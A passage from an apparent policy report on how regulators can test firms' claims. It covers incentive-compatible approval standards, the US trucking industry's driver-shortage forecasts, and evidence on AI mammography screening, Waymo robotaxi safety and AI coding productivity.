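An agency could hire a neutral investigator to look for evidence on both sides, or let opponents each argue their own side. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why two partisans can be better, even if each cares only about winning. The paper assumes that the decision-maker can't observe how hard anyone has searched, so rewards can depend only on the decision.

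Suppose an agency can loosen a rule, tighten it or leave it alone. A search for evidence in favour of either change succeeds half the time, and if both searches succeed, the findings cancel out and the rule stays. An investigator who earns a bonus whenever the rule changes has a 50% chance of earning it after searching one side. Searching both sides also gives a 50% chance, because the rule changes only if exactly one search succeeds. The second search takes effort without making the bonus more likely, so the investigator won't do it. A bonus for leaving the rule alone would be even worse, since the investigator could earn it by finding nothing.

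Now suppose there are two advocates, and each earns a bonus only if their own side wins. An advocate can win only by searching, and one who searches wins a quarter of the time, by finding something when the opponent finds nothing. So a bonus of at least four times the cost of a search is enough to make both search. *Partisan Advocates*, a later study, extends the theory to contracts that reward the information as well as the decision, and still finds that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents.

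The theory assumes that both advocates can search for evidence. The unions that opposed Zoox had no robotaxi and only a redacted file. If one side has almost no chance of finding anything, the other side's evidence will usually go unanswered, even if everyone can speak freely at the hearing.

The parties must also want different things. According to Milgrom and Roberts, when interests are sufficiently opposed, even a decision-maker who is neither expert nor suspicious can learn the relevant facts, because any fact that hurts one side helps the other, which will then reveal it. An applicant's commercial rivals may not fill this role, because they often want the same exemption or easy test.

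Adding more interested parties can leave the decision-maker worse off. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that this can happen when disclosure is costly, because each party may disclose less when it expects others to disclose. In Kim's model of civil litigation, the litigants' behaviour leaves the court more uncertain and its decisions less accurate than under a centralised procedure. The case for advocates is therefore strongest when searching for evidence takes effort that nobody can monitor, and weaker when an agency can specify the tests and see all the results.

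### Making a bluff unprofitable

The agency's standard of proof affects which firms apply, as well as how it judges the evidence they submit. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) works out how strict a test must be to deter a firm from applying when it knows its product is useless.

The firm pays *C* for a trial. If an ineffective product passes by luck, which happens with probability *α*, the firm earns *R* from sales. On average, testing an ineffective product gains the firm *αR* − *C*. To make this unprofitable, the agency must keep *αR* no greater than *C*, which means keeping the false-positive rate no higher than *C*/*R*. If a trial costs $50 million, the false-positive rate can be at most 5% when approval is worth $1 billion, and at most 0.5% when it is worth $10 billion.

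Bates and colleagues show what happens when a regulator ignores how much an applicant stands to gain from approval. Suppose a trial costs $10 million and has the usual 5% false-positive rate and 80% power. If approval is worth $100 million, the maker of a useless drug would lose $5 million on average by running the trial, so it doesn't run one. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same firm gains $40 million on average from the same trial. If there were twenty useless drugs for every effective one, and all their makers applied, 56% of approved drugs would be useless.

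The team then examined three simplified versions of how the FDA approves drugs, assuming that trials cost $50 million in total. A company would gain on average from testing a drug it knows is useless if approval would earn it more than $50 million divided by the chance that such a drug passes.

| What approval requires | Chance that a useless drug passes | Bluffing pays if profit exceeds |
|---|---|---|
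| Success in two trials | 0.0625% | $80 billion |
| Success in one trial with a stricter threshold | 0.5% | $10 billion |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.94% | about $1 billion |

The third version is looser than the FDA's normal practice, but the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after only one of two trials produced a statistically significant result.

These figures may exaggerate the danger. They leave out lawsuits, damage to a firm's reputation, sceptical insurers and the FDA's other checks. The team also chose a fairly low trial cost, because a bluffer would look for a cheap trial. The economist Aleksey Tetenov had earlier found that even a 15% false-positive rate would deter bluffing for an average drug. And firms rarely know that a product is useless. Bates and colleagues reply that companies have a nearly endless supply of abandoned drug candidates, and that a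 loose standard could make it profitable to run trials on many of them.

The rule can also favour applicants. If approval is worth only five times the cost of the trial, a false-positive rate of 20% is enough to deter bluffing, and the usual 5% will keep some good products off the market without deterring any more of it. But the rule leaves out the harm a bad product does, so a regulator worried about deaths may need a stricter standard than deterrence requires.

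The consequences are most serious when tests are cheap and profits are large, as they can be for software. Suppose an automated test costs $100,000 and approval is worth $1 billion. To deter a firm with a useless product, the false-positive rate must be no higher than 0.01%. At 5%, the firm would pay $100,000 for an expected return of $50 million. Repeated attempts make this worse, because a software firm may be able to rerun its test for almost nothing. A drug company must pay for a whole new trial each time, so if testing a useless drug is unprofitable once, it will be unprofitable every time.

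When tests are cheap, a regulator can set a stricter standard at little extra cost. In a standard statistical test with 80% power, cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 0.01% takes only about 3.4 times as much data. The stricter standard works only if chance is the main source of error. A larger sample won't help if the firm has tuned its product to the questions in the test, or if the test measures the wrong thing.

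The agency could instead require the firm to pay a deposit, which it loses if the product fails. In the software example, with the false-positive rate left at 5%, a deposit of about $53 million would make bluffing unprofitable. A firm with a good product would still expect a large gain, but a small company might not be able to raise the money.

Another option is *staged approval*, in which the agency gives permission in steps, each depending on data from the one before. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, extend the incentive rule to this case. They score the evidence so that a useless product's score starts at 1 and, on average, stays at or below 1. The chance that the score ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, and the chance that it reaches 400 is at most 1 in 400.

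Suppose entry costs $50 million. The agency could let the firm earn $500 million in profit if its product reaches a score of 20, and a further $10 billion if it reaches 400. The maker of a useless product can expect at most $25 million from each step, so on average it can't do better than break even. This holds even if the firm watches the results and chooses when to stop. The agency needs to see all the data and be able to limit how much the firm earns at each step, for example by capping the number of vehicles.

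### When should the testing stop?

A stricter standard can also drive away good products. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a firm that pays for research as it goes, while the agency watches the results. The firm gains from any approval, but the agency gains only if the product is good.

If the firm controls the timing and makes a single take-it-or-leave-it request, it stops researching once it has just enough evidence for the agency to prefer approval to rejection, so many bad products get through. If the agency can keep asking for more research, it asks for a lot, because the firm is paying. Fewer bad products get through, but firms with discouraging early results give up sooner and abandon some good ones. The agency does better if it commits in advance to a standard somewhat more lenient than the one it would otherwise insist on, because firms then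 keep researching for longer. Firms also prefer this to open-ended demands.

Henry and Ottaviani see a similar progression in American drug law. Early in the twentieth century, companies largely decided for themselves when to start selling a drug. In 1938, after a medicine containing a toxic solvent killed about 106 people, Congress required companies to submit safety data before selling a drug, and the FDA gradually gained the power to demand more evidence. Amendments in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, led towards the present system, in which the FDA can set standards before research begins.

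If research were free and instant, a standard fixed in advance would eliminate both kinds of error. But when research or delay is costly, society can be better off leaving the firm in control, because stricter arrangements make firms abandon too many good products. This is a serious argument for industry, but it counts the firm's profit as part of society's gain, which an agency with a duty to protect safety may not be entitled to do. It also assumes that the agency sees every result. An earlier draft by Henry and Ottaviani (2014) allowed for firms that withhold some results.

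The cost of testing therefore matters in both theories, and for some AI products they imply the same policy. When a firm can test software cheaply and quickly, a strict standard announced in advance will keep few good products off the market, while a loose one will attract bluffers. A robotaxi company that would have to drive 275 million miles before launch has a much better case for leniency at the start, especially if the agency at first permits only a small fleet.

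## When an industry says it is short of workers, how can a regulator tell?

Industries commonly say they need machines because they can't find enough workers. Outsiders can often check this claim. The American Trucking Associations (ATA), the main trade group for US trucking companies, has reported a shortage of truck drivers since the 1980s. More recently, it has cited the shortage as a reason to allow driverless trucks.

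*Statement of Chris Spear* (2023), the ATA president's testimony on automated trucks to a House subcommittee, says the industry was short 78,000 drivers in 2022 and would be short 160,000 by 2031. Spear asked Congress for national rules that would let driverless trucks cross state lines freely, and argued that the trucks would ease the shortage without replacing drivers.

ATA had made similar forecasts before. The table combines Spear's figures with those reported at the time by Fortune (2015), the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking, and Goodkind's *A shortage of 80,000 truck drivers is wreaking havoc* (2021). The 2015 forecast comes from a critic's compilation, the OOIDA Foundation's *ATA's "Driver Shortage" Refuted By … ATA*.

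| Year of ATA's estimate | Current or recent shortage | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 35,000 to 40,000 | about 160,000 in 2023 |
| 2017 | 36,500 (for 2016) | 174,000 by 2026 |
| 2019 | about 61,000 (for 2018) | 160,000 by 2028 |
| 2021 | 80,000 | more than 160,000 by 2030 |
| 2022 | 78,000 | 160,000 by 2031 |

The forecast has stayed near 160,000 for most of this time, while its date has moved back by eight years.

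Developers of driverless trucks repeat the American Trucking Associations' (ATA) estimate of the driver shortage. Torc's *Potential Workforce Impacts of Autonomous Trucks*, a leaflet that also quotes staff from Aurora, Waabi, Kodiak and Gatik, warns of a possible shortage of 160,000 drivers by 2030 and cites ATA's 2021 report. An agency that sees the figure in a developer's leaflet, in testimony to Congress and in the press still has only one source for it.

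At a conference in March 2025, Aurora's finance chief, David Maday, cited driver shortages and savings on drivers' wages when explaining why the company had started with trucks, according to Land Line's *'Driver shortage' myth can lead to big problems* (2025). Because a driverless truck saves a driver's wage, Aurora would have a business reason to build one even if the shortage claim were false.

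### Where the number comes from

ATA does not publish its full method. Burks, Kildegaard and colleagues (2023), in *When Is High Turnover Cheaper?*, pieced together what they could from its reports. ATA estimates how many drivers the industry needs now and uses expected freight growth to project how many it will need. It then uses census data on age and sex to project how many people will be driving trucks. The forecast shortage is the difference between the two projections.

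The consulting firm Global Insight gave a fuller account in a 2005 report for ATA. It calculated the share of each demographic group that drove trucks, projected those shares to 2014 partly from trends and partly by judgement, and forecast a shortage of 111,000 drivers for that year.

Burks and colleagues see nothing wrong with this kind of projection in principle, but it can't fully allow for how people respond to the gap. Suppose companies will want 8% more drivers than they can get at today's pay. If each 1% rise in pay attracted 1% more drivers and led companies to need 0.6% fewer, a 5% rise would close the gap. Global Insight recognised the problem and said its forecast would hold only "in the absence of substantial market adjustments".

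Trucking companies complained of a shortage in 2014, but the market adjusted. Pay rose, new drivers came in, and by 2016 the market was sluggish.

The OOIDA Foundation makes a simpler critique, comparing ATA's shortage forecasts with ATA's later figures for the same years. In 2015 ATA forecast a shortage of 73,500 for 2016, which it later put at 36,500. It forecast a shortage of about 120,000 for 2018 and later put it at about 60,000. Its forecast for 2023 was about 160,000, and its later figure was about 60,000.

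The foundation belongs to the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents truckers who own their trucks, along with some small companies. These members can charge more when trucks are scarce, and driverless trucks would compete with them. *ATA's driver shortage numbers fall short*, an article in the association's magazine, Land Line, concedes that readers may suspect a motive.

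Both sets of numbers are ATA's, so readers can accept this comparison without trusting OOIDA. It shows that ATA's forecasts were much too high. It doesn't prove the foundation's further claim that no shortage exists, because even ATA's lower figures are in the tens of thousands.

### What economists mean by a shortage

An occupation has a shortage when employers want to hire more people at the going wage than are willing to do the job. Shortages normally end because employers raise pay, which attracts applicants and leads some employers to manage with fewer staff. But a shortage can last for years if something holds pay down, new workers take years to train, or demand keeps growing faster than recruits arrive.

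None of these conditions fits trucking well. No law caps drivers' pay, and most courses for the licence take six or seven weeks. As for demand, the National Academies' *Driver Retention and Turnover in Long-Distance Trucking* (2024) found that freight prices rose and fell in cycles from 2014 to 2024, with a very large rise during the pandemic and a steep fall afterwards. If the supply of drivers had lagged behind demand throughout, prices should have kept rising.

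This chapter is part of a report on drivers' pay that Congress required, according to CCJ's *ATA contests new report questioning existence of driver shortage*. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking companies, commissioned the report. The committee that wrote the report called claims of a long-term shortage "spurious". It also said nobody outside ATA could evaluate the association's estimates, because the methods are proprietary.

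### Testing the claim

Pay is the most useful test for which data exist. If drivers had been scarce for years, their pay should have pulled ahead of pay in other jobs the same people could do. The National Academies committee compared long-distance truckload companies, which carry full trailers for hire, with residential construction. From 2006 to 2024, construction always paid more per hour, usually by $5 to $10, though the gap nearly closed for a time after the 2008 recession. The figures include office staff because no separate figures exist for these drivers.

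An earlier study, published by Stephen Burks and Kristen Monaco in a Bureau of Labor Statistics journal in 2019, found more mixed evidence. Drivers of heavy trucks earned $43,590 on average in 2016, against $40,954 in other blue-collar jobs, and employment in trucking had held up better. Burks and Monaco concluded that the market was tight, meaning that employers had to compete for staff, but they did not conclude that it had a lasting shortage. Drivers' long hours probably explain some of the difference in annual pay. Drivers' average pay rose by 27% between 2003 and 2016 while consumer prices rose by about 30%, so real pay fell slightly, although the survey behind these figures is not designed to track changes over time.

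Burks and Monaco also checked whether higher pay draws people into trucking, as it does into other occupations. Among men changing occupation, the prospect of a substantial pay rise increased the odds of becoming a for-hire truck driver by 29%. Burks and colleagues cite a later study by other researchers, which found that pay affected entry into trucking more than entry into other blue-collar jobs. Raising pay should therefore attract workers to trucking at least as well as it does to other blue-collar jobs.

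The pay test supports ATA for one period, 2019 to 2021. In an ATA survey that Spear cited, median pay for truckload drivers rose by 18% over those two years, to $69,687. Prices rose by about 6%, so real pay grew by about 11%, as one would expect in a short-term shortage. ATA's chief economist, Bob Costello, pointed to rising pay at the time but conceded that the idea of a shortage was relative and controversial (Cannon 2021, *Economist says trucking short 80,000 drivers*). The freight market then slumped in 2022, leaving the industry with too many trucks.

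A more direct test would be how long jobs stay vacant. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics does not publish vacancies for truck drivers, only for a broad group of industries that includes shops and utilities. ATA's members know how long their trucks sit idle because they have no driver, and an agency could ask them for records of this.

Hours worked are less informative. Employers short of workers usually ask existing staff to work longer, but truckers already work long weeks, and federal rules limit most of them to about 60 hours in seven days. Some drivers also respond to better pay by working less, as Costello told Heavy Duty Trucking in 2022. This helps ATA's case a little, because a pay rise might produce less extra driving than the standard theory predicts.

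The last test is whether enough qualified people have chosen to do something else. According to FreightWaves' *The Truth Behind the Driver Shortage Narrative*, FMCSA reports more than 400,000 new commercial licences a year. ATA says the industry must hire 1.2 million new drivers over a decade, or 120,000 a year. Comparing the two makes the critics' case look stronger than it is, since some new licence holders drive buses and others will never take a trucking job. Costello also told Transport Topics in 2021 that about 70,000 drivers had failed drug tests and were not trying to return. An agency would learn more by asking licence holders who have left trucking what pay and hours would bring them back.

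### A shortage or a high quit rate?

Managers who say they can't find drivers are describing a real difficulty. In ATA's own surveys, annual turnover averaged 92.7% at large truckload companies and 77.6% at small ones between 1996 and early 2023. The surveys cover only companies that chose to respond, but they are the only long-running turnover data on for-hire trucking.

High turnover leaves trucks without drivers even when applicants are plentiful. A company with 1,000 drivers and 93% turnover has to fill 930 jobs a year. If each takes three weeks to fill, about 54 trucks have no driver at any given time. With 12% turnover, the number would be about seven. An agency should therefore ask how long each job stays vacant, as well as how many vacancies there are.

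Other long-distance drivers rarely quit at such rates. Their turnover averages 11.8% at less-than-truckload companies, which combine small shipments and run between their own terminals, and 15% in the private fleets of retailers and manufacturers. Costello himself has written that these drivers generally earn more and get home more often. Truckload companies, by contrast, send drivers wherever the next load is, usually pay by the mile, and can't promise when they will be home.

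Changing this can cost a company more than replacing the people who leave. In 1997 J.B. Hunt, then the second-largest long-distance truckload company, raised its mileage pay by 35% and hired only experienced drivers. Turnover and crash rates fell by about half. But within five years the company had gone back to its lower starting pay. Burks and colleagues argue that high turnover is part of the cheapest way to run a truckload business, because customers choose mainly on price. In their model, partly automated trucks could increase turnover further.

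The American Trucking Associations (ATA) rejects much of this. In *ATA Statement on Flaws in Bureau of Labor Statistics' Driver Shortage Article* (2019), Costello said that Burks and Monaco misunderstood the industry and that ATA had always described the shortage as mainly in one part of it. Burks and colleagues agree that the problem is in long-distance truckload companies, which employ about a fifth of heavy-truck drivers. National averages could hide a shortage there. According to CCJ, ATA also objected that the National Academies had left out critical factors.

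The independent sources overlap. Burks and Monaco wrote the 2019 article and co-wrote the 2023 paper with two others, and the National Academies chapter relies heavily on both. An agency shouldn't count these as three separate confirmations. Still, their main data are public, so anyone, including ATA, can redo the comparisons.

### From too few drivers to too few good ones

ATA changed its emphasis in October 2025, when Costello told its annual conference that the country has "a quality problem around drivers, much more so than an absolute number", according to Overdrive's *DOT's Duffy killed the 'driver shortage' narrative* (2025). Spear said the industry had enough people with licences but too few who were properly trained, spoke English and didn't abuse drugs or alcohol.

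A disclosure that harms the party making it, or *statement against interest*, is easier to believe than a self-serving one. ATA's disclosure partly qualifies, since ATA gave up a figure it had used for years. But its new position also brought it closer to the government. The transport secretary, Sean Duffy, had publicly denied there was a shortage and was then trying to remove about 200,000 non-citizen drivers from the industry. Costello had also complained about drivers' quality as early as 2017, so that complaint wasn't new.

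A lack of qualified drivers would still be a shortage, though of a smaller group, and the same tests apply. If they are scarce, pay for experienced drivers with clean records should be rising faster than pay for beginners. Costello made a good argument when he asked, as CCJ reported, why companies had raised pay during a freight recession if qualified drivers were easy to find. Regulators could check payroll records to see who received those raises. J.B. Hunt's experience suggests that a company could find experienced drivers if it paid enough.

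The market tightened again in 2026. The forecasting firm ACT Research publishes an index of driver availability, on which a score below 50 means supply is shrinking. The index fell from 55 in December to 30 in March as the government withdrew licences, according to FleetOwner's *Driver shortage reemerges as fleets face fewer than 20,000 build slots*. By September, trucking companies in an industry survey were more worried about driver shortages and turnover than about the economy (Guthrie, 2026, *Driver shortage and turnover outpace economic concerns in 2026 Carrier Survey*). Freight demand was still sluggish in October, and *Why This Trucking Recovery Is Different* (Lockridge, 2026) attributes the tightening to rising costs and tougher enforcement.

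The shortage may well be real, but if companies respond by raising pay, new drivers could qualify within months. A decision to allow driverless trucks could shape the industry for decades, so an agency should be wary of basing it on a temporary shortage.

### How Britain checks employers' claims

Britain's Migration Advisory Committee, a standing panel made up mainly of independent economists, examines claims like ATA's. For years the government kept a list of shortage occupations, and employers could more easily hire from abroad for jobs on it, which gave them a reason to exaggerate shortages. The committee advised on which jobs belonged on the list. In its first review, *Skilled, Shortage, Sensible* (2008), the committee asked whether a job was skilled enough to qualify, whether it had a shortage of workers, and whether hiring migrants was a sensible response.

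The committee used twelve indicators to identify shortages, including employers' reports of jobs they couldn't fill, growth in pay, changes in employment, hours and unemployment, and how long vacancies lasted. It set a threshold for each indicator and looked for occupations that passed at least half of them. It also took evidence from employers and other interested parties, because official job categories can be too broad to reveal a shortage in one specialism. ATA could likewise argue that official categories are too broad to reveal a shortage of truckload drivers.

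The committee then considered what else employers could do, such as raise pay, train more people or change how they worked. In 2016 it reluctantly recommended keeping nurses on the list. It accepted that the shortage was real but blamed it largely on poor workforce planning and a desire to save money.

The government replaced the list in 2024. For the Temporary Shortage List it announced in 2025, it also expects a sector to have a strategy for training and recruiting workers within the country.

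The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, and official statistics can be a year or more out of date. But employers have to meet published criteria, and their own evidence is only part of what the committee considers. ATA's long-term claim would be hard to support under this procedure, because truckload pay has not pulled ahead of construction pay and other trucking employers keep their long-distance drivers by offering better terms. The claim for 2021 would have been easier to support, at least on pay.

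### What would a real shortage justify?

Driverless trucks are more valuable if goods can't move because there are too few drivers. A proven shortage would therefore strengthen the claim that automation is beneficial, but it would not be evidence that the trucks are safe. An agency should still compare automation with higher pay and better schedules as ways to relieve the shortage.

Under US law, a shortage of drivers, however severe, can't justify exempting a trucking company from a federal safety rule. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) can grant an exemption only if it finds that safety would probably be at least as high with the exemption as without it. The agency refused driverless trucks an exemption from a rule on roadside warning devices in 2024 and granted one in 2026.

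An applicant could argue that a driver shortage affects safety. Companies that can't keep experienced drivers hire beginners, who crash more often, so driverless trucks might replace some of the most dangerous drivers on the road. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on crash rates for both beginners and driverless trucks. The applicant would need to supply those rates whether or not a shortage existed.

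Claims of a shortage are more plausible in health care. The Royal College of Radiologists, the professional body for British doctors who interpret medical scans, calculated that the country had a 30% shortfall of radiologists in 2023 and forecast a 40% shortfall by 2028. The college has an interest in more posts for its members. However, radiologists take more than a decade to train, so supply responds slowly, and the National Health Service largely sets pay nationally, so individual hospitals have little freedom to raise it. Stagnant pay would therefore be weak evidence against a shortage here, and an agency should give more weight to vacancies and waiting times.

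A shortage of radiologists can also harm patients directly, because a late diagnosis may be worse than a slightly less accurate one. Need is therefore more closely tied to safety in radiology than in trucking. A regulator might reasonably accept software that is less accurate than a specialist if patients would otherwise wait months, but it would first have to know how much less accurate the software is. In February 2025 the British government announced a trial of AI in breast screening, involving nearly 700,000 women, to find out whether one specialist working with the software could safely do a job that normally takes two.

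## How can claims about benefits and about the cost of regulation be tested?

Anyone who claims that a product is beneficial is comparing outcomes with the product to outcomes without it. Only one of these will happen, so somebody has to estimate the other, and that estimate can determine whether the product appears beneficial. Software that finds 80% of cancers is better than radiologists who find 74% but worse than radiologists who find 85%. Applicants usually choose the comparison themselves.

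The best way to test these claims is to assign people at random to have the product or go without it. Researchers have done this for AI in breast screening. It is much harder to do for robotaxis, and may soon be impossible for AI coding tools.

### Breast screening

Sweden has completed a trial, MASAI, similar to the one Britain announced in 2025. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its main result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, radiologists used AI software to help spot cancers and decide whether a mammogram needed one reader or two.

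*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a paper by an expert panel, reports that radiologists using the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% less reading. False alarms did not rise significantly. In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, the difference in detection had narrowly missed statistical significance, at 6.1 per 1,000 compared with 5.1, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The trial's protocol had defined each analysis in advance, so the researchers could not simply stop when the figures looked best.

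Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some tumours would never have caused harm. So the main outcome was *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, or roughly 82 cases against 93. The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the true effect could be anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

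The researchers set out to show *non-inferiority*, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a stated margin. They had chosen a margin of 20%, and the upper end of the confidence interval fell just inside it. The trial therefore supports the claim that hospitals can save a lot of radiologists' time without missing many more cancers, but it doesn't establish that the software reduces interval cancers.

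ScreenPoint Medical, which sells the software, is less careful about this. In *What MASAI reinforces about AI in USA screening mammography* (2026), it credits its product with contributing to a 12% reduction in interval cancers and 27% fewer aggressive ones. Both percentages match the trial's counts, but the first difference could easily be chance, and Gommers and colleagues present the second only as a description. The company is also addressing American clinics, where a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram, and clinics that already use one reader can't save work by removing a second.

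The trial, funded by the Swedish government and cancer charities, is about as good as evidence of benefit gets. *Sensitivity*, the share of cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a statistically significant increase. Even this figure needs careful interpretation, because finding harmless tumours also raises sensitivity. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real, since most of the extra cancers were small, invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

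### Are robotaxis safer than human drivers?

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has no control group, so it compares its crash rate with that of human drivers in the same places. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo calculates that they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, it puts the reduction at 95%. In a blog post that September, Waymo called the data "unequivocal" and said that at least 841 people had avoided injury. Waymo estimated this number by subtracting the crashes its cars had from those it estimates human drivers would have had.

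Waymo's own staff developed the method and published it in peer-reviewed journals. The crash data come from reports that NHTSA requires from all companies running automated vehicles, and Waymo lets anyone download its mileage and the list of crashes it counted. Outsiders could see far less of Zoox's application. But the estimate for human drivers depends on several choices.

One of Waymo's choices is to raise the human crash rate to account for unreported crashes, because NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. The correction is reasonable, though Waymo acknowledges that a national estimate may not fit its cities.

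Location matters more. Waymo gives extra weight to human crash rates in the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which are often dense and dangerous. Its San Francisco benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) uses 1.27 for the San Francisco area, but it covers earlier years, doesn't correct for unreported crashes, and includes Oakland and other surrounding areas. Waymo's choice is probably closer to the conditions its cars face, but an applicant with a weaker product could use the same freedom to choose a flattering benchmark.

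Teoh and his colleagues work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. Insurers need to know which cars crash, and have less reason than Waymo to make robotaxis look safe. The team read reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated vehicles, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. About 22% met that standard. Waymo had 64 of these crashes over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers (interval 60% to 75%). IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the cars had driven few miles.

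A third comparison uses insurance claims instead of police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles. The reduction was 90% when it compared Waymo only with recent car models.

| Comparison | Driverless miles | Outcome | Waymo's rate against human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes with any injury | 82% lower |
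| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | Crashes worth reporting to police | 68% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | Crashes with any injury | 81% lower |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25 million | Bodily injury claims, against all drivers | 92% lower |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25 million | Bodily injury claims, against newer cars | 90% lower |

The three are not fully independent. IIHS relied on mileage data that Waymo provides voluntarily, and two of its authors had written a checklist for such studies with Waymo staff. Companies also write the crash reports themselves. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to classify crashes from the written descriptions in these reports, then checked the results against the reports' coded data. The model identified only seven of the 26 crashes in which the coded data showed that the automated vehicle had struck the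 other party. Of 512 crashes where the report named a police agency, the model classified 46% as too minor to report, and the descriptions of those crashes never mentioned the police. IIHS's human readers may also have missed some crashes because the descriptions left out relevant details.

Robotaxis also often travel empty, so there are fewer people in them to hurt. Jang looked at the more serious crashes of driverless vehicles from several companies. Someone was injured in 28% of these crashes, compared with 66% of similar crashes involving human drivers. When Jang counted only occupied robotaxis, the figure rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. This weakens Waymo's injury figures but can't fully account for them, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed.

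Critics object more to the choice of average human drivers as the benchmark. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and Streetsblog USA (2026) called this bar "way too low" in a headline. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating the average doesn't make a vehicle "safe". Waymo compares its software with an attentive, sober driver in simulations, but says it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. The average driver is the right comparison for an agency asking whether robotaxis reduce injuries now, but a sober driver is more suitable for an agency deciding what to demand of a machine that is never drunk.

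Waymo very probably has fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the city streets where it operates. It is less clear whether it also has fewer deaths. Waymo has now driven almost the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires, but that calculation assumes a fleet with no deaths. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because, it says, it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. Its comparisons also leave out freeways, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that its cars drive only on roads it has already mapped.

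None of this evidence applies to Waymo's competitors. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage data for IIHS to calculate a crash rate. NHTSA could fix this by requiring every company to report its miles by month and place, as Teoh and colleagues recommend.

### More code, but how much more software?

A company can also choose a measure that improves easily. AI coding tools are a good example because programmers leave a record of each stage of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

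Developers who adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more *commits*, which are saved batches of changes to code. They worked on 50% more projects but released only 30% more software. An agency that measured output by commits would therefore find six times the gain it would find by counting releases. The gap was wider for agents that work alongside the programmer, with 741% more lines of code but only 20% more releases.

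Even the number of releases may overstate the benefit. Demirer and his colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces and found more new apps, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. They blame human bottlenecks, since people still have to review, test and launch what the tools write. They can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or users haven't found them yet.

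This was not a randomised trial, and developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy period. The researchers found no sign of this in the months before adoption, and no similar effect from coding tools without AI. They used internal data from Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells one of the tools. The 30% may be too low for the newest agents because, as Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity*, the researchers did not calculate these agents' effect on releases. The agents can't release software directly.

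A measure becomes even less reliable when people know they are being judged by it. In June 2025 a software company's chief technology officer told staff to double the number of *pull requests* (proposed code changes) that each engineer completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers. The company approached its target in the tenth month. The added changes were larger, so engineers were not just splitting work into smaller pieces, and the share of changes that they later reversed did not rise. But the target did not measure the effect on review. Each reviewer had about twice as many changes to check, and human reviewers increasingly approved them without comment.

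Randomised trials would settle some of these doubts. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combined three trials involving 4,867 developers and found that an early coding assistant raised completed tasks by 26%. The research group METR ran a smaller trial in early 2025, in which experienced developers took 19% longer with AI. When METR tried again with newer tools, many developers refused to take part because they might have to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who took part held back some tasks for the same reason. METR (2026) considers the new results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit.

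As METR's difficulty shows, once a product is widely used, few people are left to compare its users with. An agency that wants to measure the product's benefit should therefore collect data before approval or introduce the product in some places first.

### What will the rule cost?

Companies that oppose a rule forecast how much worse off they would be with it than without it. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), by the economists Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson, compared cost forecasts with what happened for 28 rules, most of them American and concerned with pollution or safety at work. Forecasts of the total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for three. For the other 11, they were about right or there was too little evidence to tell.

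Opponents of industry often quote this result, but most of the forecasts came from government agencies, not companies. Forecasts of the cost *per unit*, such as per factory or per ton of pollution, were also much more accurate. For rules from the two main US agencies in the study, these forecasts were too low about as often as too high.

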